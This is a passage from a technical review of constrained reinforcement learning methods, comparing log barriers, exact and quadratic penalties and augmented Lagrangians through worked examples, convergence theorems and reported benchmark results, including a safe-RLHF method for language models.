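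IPO also met limits on the average cost per step in three tasks. CPO does not support this kind of limit, and PDO sometimes ended over it in those tasks. Liu and colleagues also added a second hazard with its own limit to Point-Gather, and IPO satisfied both limits in all three versions they tried.

The most revealing experiment loosened the Point-Gather limit from 0.1 bombs to 1. An untrained policy hits about 0.8, so this limit rules out very little. IPO and CPO each earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained versions, which shows that the limit no longer mattered for reward. But CPO's bomb count rose during training to about 1, worse than the untrained policy, while IPO's fell to about 0.25.

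According to Liu and colleagues, the methods differ in kind, because CPO pushes its cost up to the threshold while IPO keeps lowering its cost after meeting the limit. The formula for λ supports this interpretation. The implied multiplier is small when there is plenty of slack but never zero, whereas the correct Lagrange multiplier for a limit that doesn't bind is exactly zero. Whether the extra caution is useful depends on what the limit means. If any cost within the limit is acceptable, 0.25 is no better than 1, but if every bomb does harm, IPO avoided three-quarters of the harm while losing almost no reward. The base algorithms may explain part of the difference, however, because IPO builds on PPO and CPO on TRPO.

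### LB-SGD: steps too short to cross the limit

IPO's barrier is infinitely high, but a finite training step can jump over it. Usmanova and colleagues designed log-barrier stochastic gradient descent (LB-SGD) to prevent this. They consider a general problem in which a learner uses noisy measurements to optimize an unknown function under unknown constraints, and every point it tries must be safe. In reinforcement learning, trying a point means running a policy.

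The guarantee rests on four assumptions, besides conditions on the measurement noise:

- The set of feasible parameters is bounded.
- The objective and the costs are smooth, with known bounds on how steep and how curved they are.
- The learner has a starting point with some slack in every constraint.
- Near the limit there is always a direction that restores slack in every nearly exhausted constraint at once, at no less than some minimum rate. This is an extended form of the Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification, a standard condition in optimization.

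The core of the method is its step size. Let g be the gradient of the barrier objective, v the rate at which cost changes along g, and M the bound on curvature. With one constraint, the step size is the smaller of

s / ((2v + √(M·s))·|g|)

and

1 / (M + 10M/(t·s) + 8v²/(t·s²))

The first expression prevents any step from using more than half of the remaining slack. The second keeps the step short where the barrier curves sharply, so that the objective improves. Since s and v are only estimates, LB-SGD cautiously uses a lower bound for s and an upper bound for v.

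In the two-action example, M is 0 and v is 1. At t = 20, a policy at p = 0.1 gets a step size of 0.025 and moves to 0.1375. Near the optimum the step size shrinks to about 0.0016, a sixteenth of the largest stable one.

If each update uses at most half of the remaining slack, the slack never runs out, provided the estimates are right. Usmanova and colleagues set the confidence level of each estimate so that the chance of any unsafe policy during the run stays below a chosen value. They also show that the slack never falls below a fixed fraction of 1/t, although this fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of constraints grows.

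To come within ε of a stationary point, the method needs a number of measurements proportional to 1/ε⁷, so halving the error takes 128 times as much data. This total comes from about 1/ε³ steps with about 1/ε⁴ measurements each. The method needs that many steps because each one may improve the objective by as little as ε³. It needs that many measurements per step because the barrier weight 1/t has to be about as small as ε, which leaves a slack of about the same size. An error in the slack then causes an error about 1/ε times as large in the barrier's gradient, so keeping the gradient accurate to within ε requires measuring the slack to within ε². For convex problems, the total falls to about 1/ε⁶, and the result is near-optimal instead of merely stationary. Without constraints, the lower bound for finding a stationary point is 1/ε⁴, so Usmanova and colleagues attribute the extra factor of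 1/ε³ to safety.

Another test of LB-SGD used Safety Gym, with a policy of about 588,000 parameters that takes camera images as input. To get a safe start, each robot first trained on an easy task with a large goal area and then switched to a smaller one. An augmented Lagrangian had to relearn its multiplier after the switch, and its cost rose rapidly with all three robots. LB-SGD stayed safe through the switch and ended with slightly lower reward.

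This is good evidence that barriers transfer well between related tasks, but it doesn't test the theorem. The method estimated cost from a learned model of the environment, and the paper acknowledges that the model's errors violate the assumptions about measurement noise. The paper also claims that a single constraint satisfies the fourth assumption automatically, but strictly, the gradient of the cost must also stay away from zero near the limit.

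### From a stationary point to a near-optimal policy

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply LB-SGD to policy gradients and prove that the final policy is close to the best one. Their method estimates returns, costs and gradients from ordinary episodes, so it doesn't need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. The episodes are cut off after a fixed number of steps, and the method widens the safety margins to allow for this.

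They still assume a safe start and the constraint qualification, and they require the policy's log-probabilities to change smoothly with its parameters. Two further assumptions replace the convexity that IPO's proof assumed. One, bounded transfer error, limits the error that arises because the policy class doesn't contain every policy. This error is zero for a softmax table with one entry per state and action.

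The other is relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a policy's action probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and its smallest non-zero eigenvalue must stay above some constant μ. Leaving aside the transfer error, the loss in reward is then at most

m/t + (constant/μ)·|gradient of the barrier objective|

So IPO's m/t appears again, plus a second term that accounts for a gradient that is not yet zero. If μ is tiny, a small gradient is little evidence that the policy is near optimal. In the sigmoid version of the two-action example, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at the limit and 0.001 at p = 0.001. The assumption excludes exactly the policies that made a small gradient misleading. LB-SGD needs this assumption because it stops when the estimated gradient falls to 1/(2t). At t = 20 that threshold is 0.025, so a run that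 started at p = 0.001 would stop immediately.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies, including those computed by neural networks, violate the assumption as they approach determinism. To avoid this, they confine the parameters to a bounded region, which keeps some randomness in every action.

Under these assumptions, every policy in the run is safe with high probability, and the last one is near-optimal after about 1/ε⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier policy-gradient method without a simulator needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, but it guarantees only that violations average out to zero over the run, which can happen even when the run oscillates badly. Another method guarantees that the last policy is safe, but it needs about 1/ε¹⁴ samples and a simulator.

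The constants in these rates are enormous. With one constraint, the sample bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ for a discount factor of 0.99, so no experiment could follow the theory exactly. The bound also depends heavily on the constraint qualification. If two constraints conflict at the limit, so that easing one tightens the other, the guaranteed slack can shrink exponentially with t, and the batch size the theory requires then grows like e^(4t).

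Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with IPO and RPG-PD, the method with the safe last policy, on a 6 × 6 grid with two constraints and 3,000 episodes per update. All three stayed safe during training, though IPO and RPG-PD did so only with suitably chosen step sizes. After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD about 0.5. A well-tuned IPO converged faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the optimal reward. So on this small problem, the adaptive step size protected against bad step sizes but did not produce a better policy. This protection can fail when an estimate is poor, so the experiments used a recovery rule that returns to an earlier policy, collects more data and takes a smaller step.

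### Learning from human preferences

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to training language models on people's judgments of their answers. The method maximizes helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold, so the slack is the harmlessness score minus the threshold.

Nobody observes that score directly. People only answer yes or no, or pick the better of two responses. The learner also has to try slightly altered policies to find out which changes help, and those trial policies could be unsafe even when the main one is safe. Each update of the method, ZO-LBPG, therefore has three parts:

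1. Evaluators judge whether the current policy's responses are acceptable. The share of yes answers gives an estimate of the slack, and the method uses a cautious lower bound on it.
2. The method alters the policy slightly in many random directions. Evaluators compare each altered policy's response with the original's, and their choices give the gradients of helpfulness and harmlessness. Both responses use the same random seed, so they differ only where the policies do, which reduces the noise.
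3. The policy takes a barrier step under the same rule as in Ni and Kamgarpour, so no step can use up more than half the slack.

With high probability, every policy that the method runs is safe, including the altered ones. For a policy with n parameters and an error of ε, the bound on the number of human judgments grows like 1/ε⁸ + n⁵/ε⁷. Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term, 1/ε⁸, does not depend on n, but it exceeds the second term only when ε is below 1/n⁵, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With eight parameters, that means an error below about 1/33,000.

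Eight is the number they trained in their language-model experiment, as a small adapter on the frozen model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Simulated evaluators supplied the judgments, about 157 million of them over a full run of 300 updates. The baseline was a primal-dual method that learns from the same kind of feedback, and each result covers three seeds:

| | Primal-dual | ZO-LBPG |
|---|---|---|
| Policies below the harmlessness threshold | 43.5% | none |
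| Smallest estimated slack | −0.51 | +0.025 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.94 | 2.74 |

The pattern was the same on a small synthetic problem with three constraints. About two-thirds of the primal-dual policies were unsafe and none of the barrier policies were, but the primal-dual method came closer to the optimal reward.

The primal-dual method's higher helpfulness came only partly from breaking the constraint. Its feasible policies alone averaged 2.86, above the barrier's final 2.74. A developer who can train in private and discard the unsafe policies would therefore have done better with the primal-dual method here. The barrier's lower helpfulness is worth accepting when policies reach real users or real machines while they are still learning.

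## The case for exact penalties

A log barrier charges for cost even when the policy is well within its limit, so it always leaves some reward unearned. An exact penalty charges nothing up to the limit d and a fixed price κ for every unit of cost above it:

maximize J(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Advocates of this penalty want to remove the cause of the oscillation instead of damping it. If κ is constant, only the policy learns, so no multiplier can lag behind it. If κ is large enough, though still finite, the best policy under the penalty is also the best policy that meets the limit.

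### P3O: PPO with a price that switches on at the limit

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built this penalty into PPO and named the result P3O. Like PPO, it uses data from the old policy to predict how a new one will perform. With r and ε defined as in PPO and A_C as the cost advantage, P3O predicts the new policy's excess cost as

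E = average of max( r·A_C, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_C ) + (1 − γ)·(J_C − d)

and maximizes PPO's clipped reward objective minus κ·max(0, E).

The last term of E is the old policy's violation, scaled to match the advantages. The first term takes a maximum where PPO takes a minimum, so clipping never makes a new policy look safer than the unclipped estimate does.

While the predicted cost is under the limit, P3O is the same as PPO, so the implied multiplier is 0. Over the limit, the policy moves as it would under a Lagrangian with λ = κ. Adding a second constraint adds another max term but no multiplier to learn. Unlike a log barrier, the penalty is also defined for unsafe policies.

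### Exact and quadratic penalties in the two-action example

The penalized objective for the example is 2p − κ·max(0, p − 0.2). Its slope is 2 below the limit and 2 − κ above it.

With κ = 1, the slope is positive everywhere, so the optimum is p = 1 despite the penalty. With κ = 2, the objective equals 0.4 for every p from 0.2 to 1, so all of these policies are optimal. With κ = 5, the slope above the limit is −3, and the only optimum is p = 0.2, with the full reward of 0.4.

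Reaching that optimum is harder, because the slope jumps from 2 to −3 without passing through zero. Gradient steps of size 0.01 move p up by 0.02 when it is at or below the limit and down by 0.03 when it is above. Starting from p = 0.19, the policy repeatedly cycles through 0.21, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and back to 0.19. The implied multiplier is either 0 or 5 and has to average λ* = 2, so the policy is over the limit for two steps in every five.

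This is still an oscillation, but smaller steps shrink it, whereas in the plain method they only slow it down. With the step of 0.1 from the earlier examples, though, p would jump by 0.2 and 0.3, which is about as bad as the plain method.

A larger κ makes violations rarer but reduces reward. At κ = 20 and a step of 0.01, the policy is over the limit only a tenth of the time, but each correction lowers p by 0.18. On average, p is about 0.12 and the reward is about 0.24.

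A quadratic penalty avoids the jump in slope. It replaces the excess with its square:

maximize 2p − (σ/2)·max(0, p − 0.2)²

The slope is zero where σ·(p − 0.2) = 2, so the optimum is

p = 0.2 + 2/σ

With a quadratic penalty, the policy can settle, but always over the limit. With σ = 10 it ends at p = 0.4, where the purely proportional controller with a gain of 10 also ended, because both set the multiplier to 10 times the violation. With σ = 200 it ends at 0.21. The objective's curvature above the limit is σ, so the gradient step size has to stay below 2/σ. Making the violation ten times smaller takes a σ ten times larger, which makes the maximum step size ten times smaller.

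### How large κ has to be

Zhang and colleagues' exactness theorem states that the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions whenever κ ≥ λ*, or with several constraints, whenever κ is at least the largest multiplier. Let π* be the best feasible policy and e = J_C(π) − d the excess cost of any policy π. The proof rests on this chain:

J(π) − κ·max(0, e) ≤ J(π) − λ*·max(0, e) ≤ J(π) − λ*·e ≤ J(π*)

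The first inequality holds because κ ≥ λ*, and the second because max(0, e) is never less than e. The third holds if π* maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. So no policy can score higher than π* under the penalty.

But an unsafe policy can score equally well. In the two-action example, p = 1 ties with p = 0.2 at κ = λ* = 2, so the two problems do not have the same solutions. The published proof claims a contradiction, but its inequalities allow a tie. The condition has to be κ > λ*, which makes the first inequality strict for every unsafe policy. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives the strict condition in an appendix theorem but uses ≥ in a theorem in the main text.

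Nobody is likely to choose κ exactly equal to λ*, but a value just above it is not much better. In the example, p returns from a violation thirty times more slowly with κ = 2.1 than with κ = 5.

The third inequality is a more serious problem. The P3O proof derives it from π* satisfying the standard first-order conditions, which make the gradient of the Lagrangian zero. But a zero gradient does not guarantee an optimum in the weights of a neural network, and IPO's proof has the same gap.

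A change to the example shows that a penalty coefficient κ above λ can still be too small. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 2 only if it takes the risky action twice in a row, and each risky action has a cost of 0.5. The network cannot tell the two steps apart, so it uses the same p for both. The expected reward is then 2p² and the expected cost is p. The best feasible policy is still p = 0.2, with a reward of 0.08, and the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero there at λ = 0.8. By the theorem, κ = 1 should be enough. But with that penalty, the objective is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 at p = 1, compared with 0.08 at p = 0.2. The optimum becomes p = 0.2 only when κ exceeds 2.4.

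A cruder bound avoids this problem. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with a fixed max(0, ·) penalty on harmfulness. For rewards between 0 and R_max, its theorem implies that the best penalized policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if κ ≥ R_max/ε. This bound doesn't involve a multiplier. A policy gains at most R_max by breaking the limit, so the best penalized policy never incurs a larger penalty than that. The bound is general, but it requires a very large κ. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 in the original two-action example takes κ = 200, although any value above 2 would remove the violation completely.

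In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed penalty. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, but Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the model that scores harmfulness, so this result is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

### Why κ should not be too large

P3O predicts the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, and κ multiplies the resulting error. With m constraints, Zhang and colleagues bound the error in the penalized objective by

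(1 + κ·m) · γ/(1 − γ) · A_max · √(2δ)

where A_max is the largest average advantage in any state, and δ is the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The error is thus of order κ·m·√δ. With P3O's own settings (κ = 20, γ = 0.99 and δ up to 0.01) and one constraint, the bound is 294 times A_max, which is too loose to predict anything. But it shows how the error scales. Doubling κ roughly doubles it, and undoing that requires a fourfold reduction in δ, so the policy has to change more slowly.

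Zhang and colleagues use this bound to argue against quadratic penalties and log barriers, which become exact only as their weights go to infinity. The bound also makes κ hard to choose in their own method, because κ must exceed λ*, which is unknown, but not by much. They suggest either raising κ step by step during each update or rescaling the advantages to a similar spread on every task. With rescaling, they use κ = 20 throughout and report stable results over a wide range of κ values.

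Sampling noise is another reason to avoid a large κ. Suppose the two-action agent estimates its cost from batches of 1,000 actions and takes very small steps. Even when the policy is slightly below the limit, some estimates are above it, and each of these triggers the full penalty. The policy settles where the penalty averaged over batches equals 2, which is at about p = 0.197 for κ = 5 and 0.184 for κ = 20.

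### P3O's own experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS, a method that works out an ideal next policy and then fits the network to it. The two tasks, AntCircle and PointGather, resemble the circle and apple-gathering tasks in IPO's experiments, but AntCircle uses a four-legged robot. The results are averages over five seeds:

| | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CPO |
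|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle reward | 253.9 | 189.8 | 232.1 | 214.5 |
| AntCircle cost (limit 50) | 46.2 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 57.7 |
| PointGather reward | 4.57 | 3.49 | 3.14 | 3.11 |
| PointGather cost (limit 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The P3O paper understates its gains. It reports 24% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on AntCircle and 23% more on PointGather, but its table gives 34% and 31%. The reported gains over CPO are 15% and 34%, but the table gives 18% and 47%. The reported PointGather gain over FOCOPS is 31%, but the table gives 46%. Dividing each difference by P3O's reward instead of the baseline's gives figures close to the published ones.

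On AntCircle, much of P3O's gain may come from using more of the cost budget. PPO-Lagrangian used 55% of it, FOCOPS 69% and P3O 92%, and reward rose in the same order. Each extra unit of cost came with 6.2 more units of reward from PPO-Lagrangian to FOCOPS, and 1.9 from FOCOPS to P3O. This pattern is consistent with all three methods being on the same trade-off curve, with diminishing returns and P3O furthest along it. Only CPO did clearly worse, with less reward at a higher cost.

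Using the available budget is still an achievement, since someone who sets a limit of 50 wants the best policy within that limit. But a better-tuned multiplier might have done the same, because the PPO-Lagrangian baseline used OpenAI's original step sizes, which are prone to oscillation.

The PointGather results are better evidence for P3O. P3O's reward was 31% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and 46% higher than FOCOPS's, and a higher cost can't explain the difference because all three methods had almost the same cost. P3O's average cost was slightly over the limit, but well within the margin of error.

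The multi-constraint experiment used a navigation task with a limit of 25 on contact with hazards and 20 on contact with pillars. With only one penalty, P3O met the corresponding limit and broke the other. With both penalties, it ended within both limits, but at a lower reward. The two constraints became difficult at different times. Hazards surround the starting point, so the untrained agent hit them right away, but it rarely reached a pillar until it had learned to move faster. The only baseline was unconstrained PPO, so the experiment shows that P3O can handle two limits, but not that it does so better than a pair of Lagrange multipliers would.

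Some of the same researchers later made a stronger case for removing the multiplier. Feasible Actor-Critic sets a separate limit for every state and trains a second neural network to output a multiplier for each one. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced that network with a fixed penalty weight of 5. On a task where a race car must keep below a speed limit, the agent trained with the fixed penalty earned a reward of 685 at a cost of 5.4 per episode, against 632 at a cost of 7.8 for the agent trained with the multiplier network. In a more realistic driving simulator, the fixed-penalty agent reached the destination slightly more often (73% against 68%) but at a higher cost (4.3 against 3.3). Overall, the fixed penalty roughly matched the network despite being much simpler.

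### Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization: a penalty that grows with the violation

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, object that P3O's penalty pushes no harder on a very unsafe policy than on a slightly unsafe one. Their method, EPO, mixes a linear and a quadratic penalty:

α·x + (1 − α)·x²

where x is the violation, rescaled to a standard range. The linear penalty has a slope of 1 and the quadratic a slope of 2x, so the linear one pushes harder when x is below one half and the quadratic one when x is above it. EPO accordingly sets α to 1 for violations up to one half, 0.5 for violations up to 1, and 0 beyond that. The "Penalty Metric Network" of the title consists of two networks that learn to predict the violation and its square. The rule for α is fixed in advance. Close to the limit only the linear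 penalty remains, and there Gao and colleagues prove exactness for any factor strictly greater than λ*.

The version they train replaces max(0, x) with log(1 + eˣ) to remove the jump in slope at the limit. This function is smooth but never zero, and at the limit it still has half its full slope, so the penalty keeps pushing the policy away from the limit after it has become safe, much as a barrier does. In the two-action example, their smoothed linear penalty with a factor of 5 settles at about p = 0.05, while the unsmoothed one has its optimum at 0.2. The size of this effect depends on how the costs are scaled. For the smoothed version, they claim only that the policy reaches the feasible region, not that it is optimal there.

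The EPO paper tests the method on eight tasks with three seeds each. It reports that EPO satisfied the constraints faster than P3O and the other baselines on navigation tasks with unsafe starting policies. On one navigation task, the mixed penalty did better than either the linear or the quadratic penalty alone, and smoothing made training steadier. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than EPO on two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The paper attributes this to PPO-Lagrangian's slow multiplier, which lets the policy break the limit for a while.

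*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which introduces a competing method, independently reran EPO on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25 and got less favorable results. EPO's final cost was only 11 to 19 on the five locomotion tasks, but 24 to 25.2 on the four navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than EPO on seven of the nine tasks, though it exceeded the limit on four of those seven. A penalty that keeps lowering cost once it is already below the limit would explain the low locomotion costs, but not why the navigation costs were so close to the limit.

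### Central Path PPO: approaching the limit slowly

Milosevic and colleagues object to P3O for a different reason. Its penalty is zero inside the limit, so it does nothing to slow the policy's approach to the boundary. With neural networks the boundary is curved, and they argue that a policy that reaches it too early can get stuck at a poor local optimum. They prefer to follow the central path, the sequence of optimal policies that a log barrier produces as it weakens.

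Their method, C3PO, imitates this path with a penalty that moves. Let b = d − J_C be the slack of the current policy. Each update maximizes the predicted gain in reward minus

κ·max(0, predicted rise in cost − min(b, w·b))

with w between 0 and 1. In their experiments, w = 0.05 and κ = 30. A safe policy can therefore use up 5% of its remaining slack in each update without paying a penalty. If it uses all of that allowance, its slack halves about every 14 updates. The allowance never reaches zero before the slack does, so C3PO has no built-in loss like the barrier's 1/t. If the policy is over the limit, b is negative, the minimum equals b, and the update is the same as P3O's. Setting w = 1 gives P3O everywhere.

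The 5% allowance resembles LB-SGD's rule that no step may use more than half the slack, but it is only a penalty, and C3PO does not guarantee safety during training. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds, the final policies scored as follows:

| Task | C3PO reward | C3PO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,210 | 28.9 |
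| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 3,033 | 23.2 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,814 | 12.7 |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 240 | 38.8 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | 0.3 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 9.4 | 22.5 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 18.2 |

C3PO stayed within the limit on six tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on four. C3PO earned more reward than P3O, an earlier PPO-style penalty method, on five of the eight tasks, but on two of those five, CarButton and PointGoal, it was far over the limit. Milosevic and colleagues' own table therefore does not support their claim that C3PO "consistently" earns more than earlier PPO-style penalty methods while keeping more strictly to the constraints.

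C3PO's low costs are also puzzling. On Humanoid, its cost was 1.2 against a limit of 25, and it earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost was 12.7. If C3PO's slack had halved every 14 updates, training would have closed the gap. One possible reason for the low costs is that an allowance of 5% is small compared with the noise in the predicted cost, so the penalty often switches on when the policy is well below the limit.

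### Guarantees for quadratic penalties

None of the P3O, EPO or C3PO results proves that training a neural network ends at a good policy. The closest result to such a proof is for the quadratic penalty. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study an agent that explores under a constraint. Instead of reward, it maximizes the entropy of its visit frequencies, which is highest when it visits all states and actions equally often. Their method subtracts β times the squared violation from this entropy and takes ordinary policy-gradient steps.

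They prove that the last iterate is, on average, within ε of the best achievable entropy and over the limit by at most ε. This requires β to grow like 1/ε, as the two-action example suggests, since its quadratic penalty has β = σ/2 and its violation is 2/σ, which equals 1/β. The method takes about 1/ε² updates with about 1/ε⁴ episodes each, or about 1/ε⁶ episodes in total. The batches have to be large partly because the gradient of a squared violation depends on the product of the violation and its gradient, and estimating both from the same data biases the result.

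Ni and Kamgarpour's barrier method has the same 1/ε⁶ rate and also keeps every policy safe throughout, which a quadratic penalty does not. But Wolf and colleagues need neither a safe starting policy nor a strictly feasible one. Strong duality is enough, and a single feasible policy ensures it when the constraints are linear. Both proofs rely on the problem being convex in visit frequencies. To apply this to policy parameters, Wolf and colleagues assume that small changes in the frequencies correspond to small changes in the parameters. They verify this assumption for tables of bounded parameters, but not for neural networks.

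They compared the method with a tuned primal-dual method by counting how many policies from late in training exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01. On a grid world, 92% of the penalty method's policies passed this test, compared with 51% of the primal-dual method's. On a task where a cart swings up a pole while staying within a set range, the figures were 94% and 53%. Too large a β mainly slowed training. On the grid world, raising it from 1 to 100 doubled the time to convergence, from 5,000 to 10,000 epochs.

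## The case for augmented Lagrangians

A quadratic penalty responds to a violation at once, but with any finite factor σ it leaves the policy over the limit. A multiplier can hold the policy exactly at the limit, but it responds late. Augmented Lagrangians combine the two. The penalty restrains the policy while the multiplier is still wrong, and it has less to correct as the multiplier approaches its correct value, so σ never has to become very large. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell each proposed this combination in 1969 for general constrained optimization.

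### From a slack variable to an effective multiplier

A squared penalty suits an equality constraint, because it grows with deviations in either direction. A cost limit is an inequality, so the derivation first turns it into an equality. Let e = J_C(π) − d be the excess cost, and let z ≥ 0 stand for the unused part of the cost budget. A policy is feasible exactly when some z makes e + z = 0. The augmented Lagrangian for this equality is

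J(π) − λ·(e + z) − (σ/2)·(e + z)²

For any given policy, the best z is −λ/σ − e, or 0 if that is negative. Either way, e + z equals max(e, −λ/σ). Substituting this removes z:

J(π) − (max(0, λ + σ·e)² − λ²) / (2σ)

The gradient with respect to the policy parameters is

∇J − max(0, λ + σ·e)·∇J_C

So the policy moves as it would under a plain Lagrangian with the effective multiplier max(0, λ + σ·e), where λ reflects past violations and σ·e reflects the present one. If the policy is under budget by more than λ/σ, the effective multiplier is zero and only reward affects the update.

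The classical method alternates between two steps. It maximizes this objective over policies with λ fixed, and then it updates

λ ← max(0, λ + σ·e)

This sets λ to the effective multiplier. At the maximum the gradient above is zero, so the policy is already a stationary point of the plain Lagrangian at that multiplier. The update keeps this balance between reward and cost, and the next round only has to remove the remaining violation.

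### The two-action example in two rounds

With λ = 0 and σ = 10, the objective for the example is 2p − 5·max(0, p − 0.2)². Its maximum is at p = 0.4, and a quadratic penalty alone would remain there. The effective multiplier at that point is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so λ becomes 2. The second round maximizes 2p − 5p² + 0.2. Its only maximum is at p = 0.2, which gives the full reward of 0.4. The violation is now zero, so λ stays at 2.

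At λ = 2, the plain Lagrangian has the same value for every policy, and the quadratic term breaks this tie. It does so with σ = 10, which allows gradient steps of up to 0.2. The quadratic penalty alone needed σ = 200, and steps below 0.01, just to get within 0.01 of the limit.

A smaller σ also works, but more slowly. With σ = 1, successive rounds give p = 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the policy is fully risky for two rounds before the multiplier is large enough to reduce p.

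The example converges this quickly because its reward is linear, so the effective multiplier is 2 wherever the policy settles between the extremes. If the expected reward were 2p − p² instead, λ* would be 1.6, and successive rounds with σ = 10 would give p = 0.333, 0.222 and 0.204, dividing the violation by 6 each time. With σ = 100, each round would divide it by 51.

The quadratic term can also rescue problems in which no multiplier works by itself. Consider again the agent that earns 2 only by taking the risky action twice in a row, with expected reward 2p² and expected cost p. At λ = 0.8 the plain Lagrangian equals 0.08 + 2·(p − 0.2)², so the best feasible policy, p = 0.2, is its minimum. Adding the quadratic term changes this to

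0.08 + (2 − σ/2)·(p − 0.2)²

wherever the effective multiplier is positive, and p = 0.2 becomes the maximum once σ exceeds 4. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* draws on a classical result that generalizes this. Under standard regularity conditions, every strict local solution of a constrained problem becomes a local optimum of the augmented Lagrangian when σ is large enough.

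### The likeness to proportional control

Deep reinforcement learning rarely solves each round fully. Suppose instead that the policy and the multiplier both take very small steps at the same time. With x = p − 0.2, and as long as the effective multiplier is positive, the example follows

dx/dt = 2 − λ − σ·x

dλ/dt = x

Eliminating λ gives the same spring equation as proportional control, with σ in place of the gain K. So σ = 2 returns the policy to the optimum fastest without oscillation, and σ = 10 makes the return slow. This is consistent with the two-round solution above because λ moved by σ times the violation in each round there, while here the speed of λ does not depend on σ.

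The damping stops when the effective multiplier reaches zero. With λ = 2 and σ = 100, this happens below p = 0.18. From there, p rises at its undamped rate until it is back within λ/σ of the limit.

Stooke and colleagues noticed the similarity in 2020 but argued that proportional control was better. One of their objections was that the penalty also adds σ·e times the curvature of the cost to the damping, and this term can be negative. But proportional control adds the same term, because their damping formula includes λ times the curvature of the cost, and under proportional control λ contains K·e. With K = σ the two formulas are identical.

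*Dual Optimistic Ascent* shows that, for equality constraints, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of policies if K = σ and the starting multipliers correspond. For inequality constraints, the sequences differ because the augmented method cuts off negative values in two places instead of one, but both methods converge locally to the same solutions.

This equivalence requires one policy step per multiplier update, but PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch of data. Under PID control, λ stays fixed during those steps, whereas the effective multiplier of an augmented Lagrangian changes with the predicted cost. In the example, if the policy trains to convergence between updates, proportional control still sends p to 0 or 1 at every multiplier other than 2, while the augmented Lagrangian brings p to 0.2 in two rounds. *Dual Optimistic Ascent* therefore recommends the explicit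 augmented Lagrangian when training takes several policy steps per multiplier update.

### Li and colleagues: a limit at every time step

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) presents an early version for deep reinforcement learning. It requires the expected constraint value g to be at most zero at every time step. This is stricter than a limit on the total, under which very safe steps can offset unsafe ones. In the paper's small linear control problem, the best controller under the summed limit breaks the constraint at the second step.

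Their solution is to replace g with max(0, g). Safe steps then count as zero and can't offset anything, so the sum is zero only if every step is safe. The agent trains on the modified reward

r − λ·max(0, g) − (σ/2)·max(0, g)²

With λ and σ fixed, this is an ordinary reward that any standard algorithm can maximize. After each round of policy training, λ rises in proportion to the expected total of the clipped violations, and σ grows by a constant factor. The method doesn't need a safe starting policy.

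Because the clipped violations are never negative, λ can rise but never fall. This prevents oscillation, but it also means λ can't correct an overshoot. If g is either 0 or 1, as in one of the test problems, g² equals g, so the quadratic term only has the same effect as adding σ/2 to λ.

Li and colleagues prove that the reward approaches the best achievable as σ goes to infinity, provided an optimal policy exists that never violates the constraint. A quadratic penalty without a multiplier has the same kind of guarantee, so the theorem doesn't show that the multiplier helps.

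### APPO and its growing penalty

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the usual limit on average cost. Their method, APPO, puts the slack-variable objective into PPO. It predicts a new policy's reward and cost from the old policy's data, with the same pessimistic clipping as P3O, and applies the effective multiplier to the predicted violation. (The practical objective as printed subtracts the old policy's violation where the derivation adds it. This must be a misprint, since it would weaken the penalty on an unsafe policy.)

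APPO's penalty takes effect before the policy reaches the limit, once the remaining budget is less than λ/σ, whereas P3O's starts only after a violation. Dai and colleagues argue that APPO's earlier start makes cost control steadier.

They prove that above some finite σ, the augmented problem has the same feasible optimal solutions as the constrained one. This is a weaker form of exactness than P3O's. P3O's penalty needs no multiplier at all, but APPO still has to learn λ, and until it does the policy misses the limit. Dai and colleagues show that near the optimum the violation is about

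(λ* − λ) / σ

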